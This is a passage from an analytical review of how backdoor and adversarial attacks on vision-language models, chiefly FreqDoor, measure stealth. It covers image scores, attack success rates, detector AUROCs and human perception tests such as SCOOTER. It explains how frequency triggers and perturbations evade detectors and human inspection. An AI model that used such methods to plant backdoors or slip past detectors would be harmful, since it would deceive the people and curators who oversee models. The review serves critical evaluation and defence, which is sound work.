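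| 15% (default) | 27.75 | 0.903 | 0.555 | 0.575 | 84.4% |
| 25% | 24.09 | 0.858 | 0.549 | 0.568 | 94.0% |
| 35% | 21.44 | 0.804 | 0.540 | 0.553 | 92.0% |
| Low frequencies only | 29.23 | 0.957 | 0.555 | 0.565 | 50.4% |
| Middle frequencies only | 45.60 | 0.995 | 0.553 | 0.556 | 4.0% |
| High frequencies only | 47.68 | 0.997 | 0.561 | 0.555 | 3.2% |

Raising the share from 5% to 25% triples the ASR but also increases the typical change from about 6 to 16 levels per pixel value. PSNR and SSIM put the four strengths in the same order. Raising the share from 25% to 35% worsens the image scores without improving the ASR. The drop in ASR from 94.0% to 92.0% is probably not meaningful. Every ASR in the mixing experiment is a multiple of 0.4 percentage points, which suggests 250 test images, so the drop would amount to five images.

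The high-frequency trigger has the best image scores by far, with a typical change of about one level, but its ASR is only 3.2%, which would be 8 images out of 250. Even those may not be due to the trigger, and the paper gives no ASR for clean images to compare against.

To show that an attack is both effective and hard to see, researchers need image scores and an ASR from the same setting. Combining a PSNR of 47.68 dB with an ASR of 94.0% would describe an attack that nobody has demonstrated. Prodhan and colleagues don't combine them. They describe the trade-off openly and chose 15% as a compromise. In their abstract, however, they call the trigger imperceptible and give an ASR of 99.8% for InstructBLIP, which comes from a table without image scores. The default row is the nearest complete result, with a PSNR of 27.75 dB, an SSIM of 0.903 and an ASR of 84.4%.

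Those image scores are lower than the scores for the standard noise that viewers readily noticed in *Hide and Seek*, but this kind of trigger might be easier or harder to see than noise.

The choice between PSNR and SSIM also changes which working trigger counts as closest to the original. The low-frequency trigger has a lower PSNR than the 5% mix but a higher SSIM, probably because its changes are smooth. It also has a higher ASR, so by SSIM it is both stealthier and more effective than the 5% mix, while by PSNR it is more effective but less stealthy.

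### What the experiment held fixed

Prodhan and colleagues trained each model once and changed the trigger only at test time. The ASR at 5% may therefore be low partly because the test trigger differed from the one the model learned. A model trained on the weaker trigger might respond to it more often. The same applies to the high-frequency trigger.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in *IU* by training their trigger generator separately for each PSNR limit, and ASR still fell as the limit rose. A trigger therefore probably loses some effectiveness as it gets fainter, but the FreqDoor figures don't show how much it would lose after retraining.

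The PSNR values also seem inconsistent with the paper's formula for the trigger, which leaves frequencies outside the selected band untouched. Under that formula, tripling the mixing share from 5% to 15% should triple every pixel difference, apart from clipping at black and white, and lower PSNR by 9.5 dB, but PSNR fell by only 5.2 dB. The four values fit a fixed error, equivalent to a PSNR of about 34 dB, plus an error that grows with the square of the share. The fixed error, which the mixing share doesn't control, likely comes from a separate "unmasked-region mixing ratio" that the description of the experiment mentions but the formula omits.

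### What METEOR hides when the backdoor rarely activates

On InstructBLIP, METEOR falls only from 0.558 to 0.549 as the share rises from 5% to 25%. Prodhan and colleagues remove the attacker's text before scoring, so the result suggests that the rest of the captions stayed largely intact.

However, the average includes captions in which the backdoor didn't activate. At a 5% share, about two thirds of the InstructBLIP captions lack the attacker's text and are probably close to normal. So the text score can look good just because the attack usually failed.

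This matters more for BLIP-2:

| Share of the other picture | ASR | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.4% | 0.465 | 0.558 |
| 15% | 89.6% | 0.382 | 0.507 |
| 25% | 99.2% | 0.372 | 0.511 |

METEOR falls by a fifth as the ASR rises. The three values fit a mixture in which captions score about 0.50 when the backdoor doesn't activate and 0.37 when it does. The same mixture predicts a METEOR of 0.425 for the low-frequency trigger, which had an ASR of 56.0%, close to the actual score of 0.429. If this reading is right, activation lowers a BLIP-2 caption's METEOR score by about a quarter, and most of that drop doesn't appear in the 5% row. Scoring outputs with and without the attacker's text separately would confirm this or rule it out.

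The main results also show more damage than the paper's discussion suggests. On Flickr8k, Prodhan and colleagues use BLIP-2 as their example, where adding the trigger lowered METEOR by 3% (from 0.536 to 0.521), and report a similar trend for the other two models. But METEOR fell by 15% on InstructBLIP (from 0.600 to 0.508) and by 16% on LLaVA (from 0.561 to 0.473), while ROUGE-L fell by only 3% and 4%. As with TrojVLM, the captions may have lost some detail.

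### The same image scores on three models

The table gives the image scores and attack success rate (ASR) at the default setting, followed by the detector results. One of the detectors, Beatrix, looks for unusual combinations of activations inside the model. The trigger's image scores are nearly identical for all three models, because the researchers create the altered image without using the model. The other results vary widely across the models.

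| Model | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | ASR | Beatrix AUROC | STRIP AUROC | Spectral Signatures AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 27.75 | 0.903 | 89.6% | 0.990 | 0.870 | 0.583 |
| InstructBLIP | 27.75 | 0.903 | 84.4% | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.485 |
| LLaVA | 27.74 | 0.902 | 46.8% | 0.578 | 0.433 | 0.463 |

Beatrix separates clean from triggered inputs almost perfectly on BLIP-2 but does little better than chance on LLaVA. PSNR and SSIM cannot predict that difference because their scores are the same in both cases. The paper's abstract leaves out the Beatrix results and reports only two of the nine detector results, the AUROCs of 0.485 and 0.463 for Spectral Signatures.

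The AUROC of 0.990 conflicts with another result from Prodhan and colleagues, who also report that Beatrix caught 57.6% of triggered inputs on BLIP-2 while flagging 5% of clean ones. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Up to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the area can be at most 0.05 × 0.576, or 0.029, and the rest of the curve can add at most 0.95. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.979 if both figures come from the same data. The models still differ regardless of which figure is right, because Beatrix caught only 5.0% of triggered inputs on LLaVA at the same false-alarm rate.

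STRIP's results on LLaVA are also hard to use because the detector was poorly calibrated. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but STRIP flagged 53.1% of clean inputs and only 34.4% of triggered ones. The detector failed as they set it up, but this doesn't show that a better-calibrated version would fail too.

Results can also differ between studies of the same model. Lyu and colleagues tested VLOOD on BLIP-2 and found that Beatrix caught only 3.57% of the poisoned samples. They explained that Beatrix looks for a target class, which a captioning model doesn't have. Its much better result against FreqDoor suggests that it can work without one, although the two groups may have adapted the detector differently.

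Blurring the images also affects the models differently. On Flickr8k, a Gaussian blur reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 75.9% for InstructBLIP and from 98.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA.

Image scores vary between models when an attack computes its perturbation from the target model. *VIP* (2025), an attack meant to keep VLMs from detecting objects in a chosen part of an image, has SSIMs above 0.85 on InstructBLIP and a version of BLIP-2, but only above 0.75 on LLaVA. A paper on such an attack needs to report image scores for each model, whereas one set is enough for a fixed trigger like FreqDoor's.

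### Missing and inconsistent figures

Prodhan and colleagues report no test with human viewers, so their evidence that the trigger is imperceptible is the image scores and example pictures. They also conclude that the trigger provides "improved visual stealthiness", but they give no PSNR or SSIM for any of the seven rival attacks in their main comparison, so readers can't tell from the scores what it improves on.

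At the default setting, the ASRs in the mixing experiment are well below the main results for Flickr8k:

| Model | Mixing experiment, default setting | Main result, Flickr8k | Main result, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89.6% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 84.4% | 99.8% | 83.6% |
| LLaVA | 46.8% | 98.4% | 54.5% |

The paper doesn't name the dataset for this experiment. The close match for two of the models suggests it is COCO, which would mean that the 99.8% and the image scores come from different pictures. But the text scores don't fully support this explanation. With the trigger present, BLIP-2's METEOR is 0.478 in the main COCO results and 0.382 in the mixing experiment, even though the ASRs are almost the same.

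FreqDoor's METEOR scores also appear to be on a different scale from those of the rival attacks. On clean Flickr8k images, BLIP-2 scores 0.536 with the FreqDoor backdoor and 0.306 with VLOOD. Without a backdoor, it scored 0.308 in tests by Lyu and colleagues and 0.314 in tests by Shen and colleagues. A backdoor is very unlikely to improve captions that much, especially as FreqDoor's ROUGE-L is lower than VLOOD's (0.569 against 0.605). The most plausible explanation is that Prodhan and colleagues used different METEOR code.

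They probably didn't rescore the rivals with that code, because the rivals' figures are almost identical to those Lyu and colleagues published. If so, the METEOR scores aren't directly comparable. It is safer to compare each attack's scores with and without its trigger. On BLIP-2, METEOR fell by 3% for FreqDoor and 5% for VLOOD, while ROUGE-L fell by 5% for FreqDoor and 2% for VLOOD, so neither attack clearly preserves captions better.

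The FreqDoor results also omit an unattacked model scored with the same code. They compare clean and triggered images on the backdoored model, so they can't show how much the backdoor training changed the model's ordinary performance, which the paper claims to preserve.

The paper's BLEU scores are inconsistent. For BLIP-2 on clean Flickr8k images, BLEU is 0.1343 in the text and 0.3416 in the main table, although the METEOR and ROUGE-L scores match. In the frequency experiment, BLIP-2 has a clean BLEU of 0.1347, close to the figure in the text. Two different BLEU calculations or a drafting error could explain the discrepancy. The preprint still contains placeholder text from its journal template, so a later version may correct some of these problems.

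### How other papers combine the scores

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports image scores for rival attacks, which FreqDoor lacks. It uses SSIM, LPIPS and three other similarity metrics, so the comparison depends less on one formula, although all five are full-reference metrics. The paper also measures how well the model's responses match the ones the attacker wanted. A high text score therefore means that the attack succeeded, whereas in FreqDoor it means that the rest of the caption stayed intact.

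*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also scores captions by their similarity to the attacker's target text. It reports PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and BRISQUE. BRISQUE estimates how natural an image looks without using the original, so it better matches the position of a viewer who sees only the altered image, though it is still an automatic estimate.

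Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, combine image and text scores into a single number. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, makes medical VLMs give wrong but plausible diagnoses. A language model judges how well each attack changed the diagnosis, and a medical image model measures the similarity between the original and altered images. The published combined scores are equal to the product of the two, apart from rounding. These are the results on QwenVL:

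| Budget (out of 255) | Text score | Image similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Ghosh and colleagues intended the combined score to reward attacks that are both effective and imperceptible. But the score is highest at the largest budget, because image similarity falls by only 8% while the text score rises by 72%. Because the combined score is a product, it can also hide differences between attacks. On another model, InternVL, two rival attacks, AttackVLM and M-Attack, both have a combined score of about 0.52, although their image similarities are 0.83 and 0.75.

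The paper has some human evidence for its image score. Three medical interns rated how well the attacks preserved image quality, and gave MedFocusLeak 3.5, M-Attack 3.1 and FOA-Attack 1.5. The similarity scores are in the same order, at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.59. Three attacks are too few to establish a reliable relationship between the ratings and the scores, but FreqDoor has no comparable check.

An attack can also cause harm without changing the model's output text. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a VLM's answer stayed the same while its measured confidence changed. A system that accepts only confident answers could then accept wrong ones and reject correct ones. In one test on the InternVL model, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

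ROUGE-L between the original and attacked answers would be a perfect 1. The budget of 8 out of 255 keeps PSNR above 30 dB. The researchers also checked the answers on images saved in 8-bit form, so the 30 dB minimum applies to images an attacker could send.

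## What evidence would support a claim of stealth?

The evidence has to match the kind of stealth a paper claims. PSNR and SSIM can accompany the tests in this table but can't replace them.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who have the original can't see the change | Side-by-side trials | Viewers find the altered image no more often than by guessing |
| The image looks natural on its own | Trials without the original | Viewers flag altered and clean images about equally often |
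| Detectors miss the attack | Several kinds of detector, each at a stated false-positive rate | The detection rate is close to the false-positive rate |
| The backdoored model behaves normally | Clean inputs, given to the backdoored model and an unattacked one | Accuracy or text scores are nearly equal, and the attacker's output doesn't appear |

AUROC alone is not enough to show that altered images evade a detector, because it averages over false-positive rates that no defender would accept. Suppose one detector catches 30% of altered images with no false positives and can't tell the rest from clean ones, which gives it an AUROC of 0.65. A second detector, whose scores for clean and altered images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can have the same AUROC. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches 31% of altered images and the second about 4%. Measuring such a low rate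 takes many clean images. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 clean images, its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A drop in accuracy on clean inputs can expose an attack that has good image scores. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) reports 30.2 dB PSNR and 0.968 SSIM for WaNet's warp on CIFAR-100. The backdoored classifier labelled 66.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 73.3% for an unattacked one.

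### Running a human test

To test whether people can see a change at all, researchers can show them the original image with an exact copy and an altered version. The altered version should appear to the left or right of the copy at random. Viewers must say which of these two differs from the original, so guessing is correct 50% of the time. This forced choice removes most of the effect of suspicion, because a viewer who distrusts every image still has to pick one.

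A test of natural appearance should show viewers a clean image and an altered version of a different photograph, then ask which was altered. If both came from the same photograph, viewers could find the change by comparing them. This test is stricter than ordinary inspection because viewers know that one of the two images is altered, whereas a dataset curator wouldn't know that any were. Passing is therefore strong evidence of stealth, but an attack that fails might still escape a curator.

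Any test with human viewers should include some plainly altered images to check that viewers are paying attention and understand the task. Researchers should show images at their original pixel size or report how much they enlarged or shrank them. They should also report the viewing time, because a result from five-second glances doesn't apply to someone who zooms in or switches between two versions of an image.

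If viewers judge single images instead, the test also needs clean images as controls. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 out of 255, and 27.4% at a budget of 8. They also wrongly flagged more clean images at the lower budget, so the gap between the two flagging rates shrank by more than the 14.6-point fall in detections.

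The same paper compares four attacks. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images and about 30% from each of the other two attacks. Because each participant had to pick half the images, these four rates must average 50% however well the perturbations are hidden. The test can therefore rank the attacks but can't show whether any of them is invisible.

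### How many judgements are enough?

If viewers give n independent answers and a share p is correct, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 50% of 400 answers are correct, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 45.1% to 54.9%. Suppose viewers see the change in a share d of trials and guess between two options in the rest. They are then correct in d + (1 − d)/2 of trials, so a true rate of 54.9% corresponds to a d of 9.8%. Even when the result is exactly at chance, viewers could still be seeing the change in almost one trial in ten. Reducing the margin to one point, which would limit d to about 2%, takes about 9,600 answers.

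A test with no detections has a similar limit. If viewers noticed the trigger in 5% of trials, the probability of no detections in 60 trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty trials without a detection therefore still allow a true rate near 5%. At that rate, a curator who looked once at each of 5,000 poisoned images would notice the trigger in about 250. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a detection.

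Repeated answers from one person are not independent, because people differ in eyesight, patience and experience. Eight people who judge 50 pairs each give 400 answers. If one person in ten can see the change, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight can, in which case their answers provide no evidence about the people who can. A rough correction is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the 400 answers are equivalent to about 116 independent ones, and the margin grows to 9.1 points. Answers about the same image are also related, since changes are easier to see in some images than in others.

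*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a forced-choice test in which 20 participants, whom the researchers had briefed on typical triggers, looked for the one poisoned image in each group of five. They missed it 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% expected from guessing. The test used 200 groups from each of three datasets, and the reported percentages are consistent with 4,000 answers per dataset, which would mean that every participant judged every group. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be 1.2 points, and participants could have recognised about 2% of the poisoned images. If the answers carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the margin would be 5.5 points, and participants could have recognised about 7%. Under either assumption, the test is good evidence that participants rarely recognised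 the trigger.

### SCOOTER's test and threshold

*SCOOTER* provides a complete procedure and software for testing whether altered images look unmodified to people who don't have the originals. Fazlija and colleagues designed it for unrestricted adversarial examples, which may change colours, textures or whole regions with no limit on pixel differences.

Participants come from Prolific, an online research platform. They first take a five-image colour-vision test, and a single mistake disqualifies them. They then see six pairs of images and must identify the modified image in at least five. In the main study, they rate 106 images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are clean photographs, 50 come from one attack, and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are obviously corrupted images, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone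 who fails two or more checks is excluded. The researchers preferred a rating scale to forced choice because it records each viewer's confidence.

Under SCOOTER, an attack counts as imperceptible if the mean ratings of its images and of the clean photographs are within 0.2 of each other. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a small study may fail to find a difference that exists. SCOOTER instead uses an equivalence test called two one-sided tests. It starts by assuming that the means differ by more than 0.2 and requires evidence against this in both directions, each with a p-value below 0.05. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −0.2 and +0.2, so an attack can't pass just because few people took part. The calculation uses a mixed-effects model to account for differences between participants and between images.

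The researchers chose 0.2 after drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. The groups' mean ratings of clean photographs differed from the mean for the whole experiment by up to 0.19. The threshold reflects how much ratings vary between groups of viewers, not how large a difference would alert a curator. Because it applies to averages, an attack can also meet it with a few bad images. If 5% of an attack's images were rated −2 instead of +1 and the rest looked clean, the mean would fall by only 0.15.

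In the main study, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for clean photographs. The published collection contains about 3,000 real and 7,000 adversarial images. These are the results for the six attacks:

| Attack | ASR | Mean rating, clean | Mean rating, altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
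| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

(SemAdv shifts an image's hue and saturation. It is not the attribute-editing attack in *SemanticAdv*. The diffusion attacks use an image-generating model to make their changes.)

All six attacks failed to produce imperceptible images, and the smallest difference was more than five times the threshold of 0.2. A failed equivalence test is normally inconclusive, but here the p-value for the upper limit rounded to 1.000 for every attack, which is strong evidence that the true differences exceed the threshold. A seventh attack, tested separately, also failed, with a difference of 1.01.

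Of the six attacks in the table, AdvPP and ACA had the lowest ratings for clean photographs. Participants probably became less sure of real photographs when the altered ones were harder to recognise. Clean controls therefore need to be rated in the same session as the altered images. If NCF's clean ratings had been used as the baseline, AdvPP's difference would have been 1.55 instead of 1.11.

The attacks might be harder to notice in other conditions. The target classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. The participants also had a median age of 29 and used screens of different resolutions.

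### Cost and careless answers

A SCOOTER study takes 50 participants about 18 minutes each and costs about $293. As a cheaper check, Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate every image on the same scale, for less than $5 per attack. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real images and negative ratings to 89 to 95% of the images from four of the attacks. It gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's, although people could tell that AdvPP's images were altered. If GPT-4o consistently flags an attack, researchers have good reason to expect that people will notice it too, but an attack it doesn't flag still needs a human test. Later models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with human viewers first.

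Crowd workers can also answer at random, as they apparently did in the failed pilot for *Hide and Seek*. In SCOOTER's first experiment, 33 of the 128 people invited failed one of the two preliminary tests, and five more failed the attention checks. Random answers make an attack look stealthier, because they pull the ratings of clean and altered images together. If half the participants answered at random, a true difference of 0.3 would shrink to 0.15, and the attack would pass as imperceptible in a large enough study.

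### Uses for PSNR and SSIM

PSNR and SSIM are still useful before a human test. PSNR is a good check on code, since moving every pixel value by 8 out of 255 must give 30.07 dB. If an attack with that budget scores lower, either it has exceeded the budget or the calculation is wrong. Authors can also use both scores to compare strengths of one kind of perturbation, then pay viewers to judge only two or three settings. They shouldn't screen different kinds of perturbation this way, because they could reject a slight warp and keep a conspicuous patch.

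The scores are much less useful for identifying individual images that viewers will accept, at least when the changes are unrestricted. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 full-reference metrics, including PSNR and SSIM, with the mean rating of each altered image. TOPIQ, a learned metric, was the most consistent, but its rank correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3. It reached 0.46 for SemAdv and was near zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. Too few ratings may explain some of the weak correlations, since ACA's images had only about two each, but this explanation is less convincing for AdvPP, whose images had about ten each.

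### What to report with the scores

A paper that reports PSNR or SSIM should also give:

- the software and version, with its data range, window, colour handling and any resizing
- the image size and the attack's settings
- the spread across images, with the worst examples shown
- the lowest local score within each image, which can expose a small patch
- whether the scores are for poisoned training images or triggered test images
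- the ASR at the same setting, and for a backdoor the poisoning rate and clean accuracy.

Published scores can be impossible to compare when papers omit the attack settings. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 40.5 dB for BppAttack, which reduces the number of shades in an image, while Yin and colleagues measured 20.06 dB. Without dithering, rounding each pixel value to one of 32 evenly spaced shades gives about 40.6 dB, and to one of four gives about 20.3 dB. The two groups may therefore have run the attack at very different strengths.

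Some attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. In one of these, Narcissus, poisoned CIFAR-10 training images averaged 24.2 dB PSNR and 0.818 SSIM, while triggered test images averaged 14.9 dB and 0.532. The training scores are relevant to someone who inspects the training data, and the test scores to someone who inspects inputs to the finished model.

Without the attack success rate, a backdoor that doesn't work can look stealthy. BppAttack's images on Tiny-ImageNet had a PSNR of 40.57 dB. The attack succeeded 98.43% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned, but only 4.72% of the time with 0.3% poisoned. The failed backdoor at 0.3% also left much less trace in the model's features.

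Tajalli and colleagues propose a broader reporting standard for backdoors. They tested ten attacks and measured the traces each leaves in the image, in the model's features and in its parameters. Across 76 backdoored models, the image metrics correlated fairly well with one another (the average rank correlation within each dataset was 0.69). The average was −0.09 between image and feature metrics, and −0.28 between image and parameter metrics. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places.

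Tajalli and colleagues recommend that authors say which kind of stealth they mean, and report at least one metric of each kind if they claim stealth in general. Authors should also report the attacker's assumed access, the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Tajalli and colleagues advise against a single standard score because attackers could optimise for it. Their reporting template doesn't require a test with viewers or detectors' false-positive rates, so an author could follow it completely and still have no direct evidence that people can't see the trigger.
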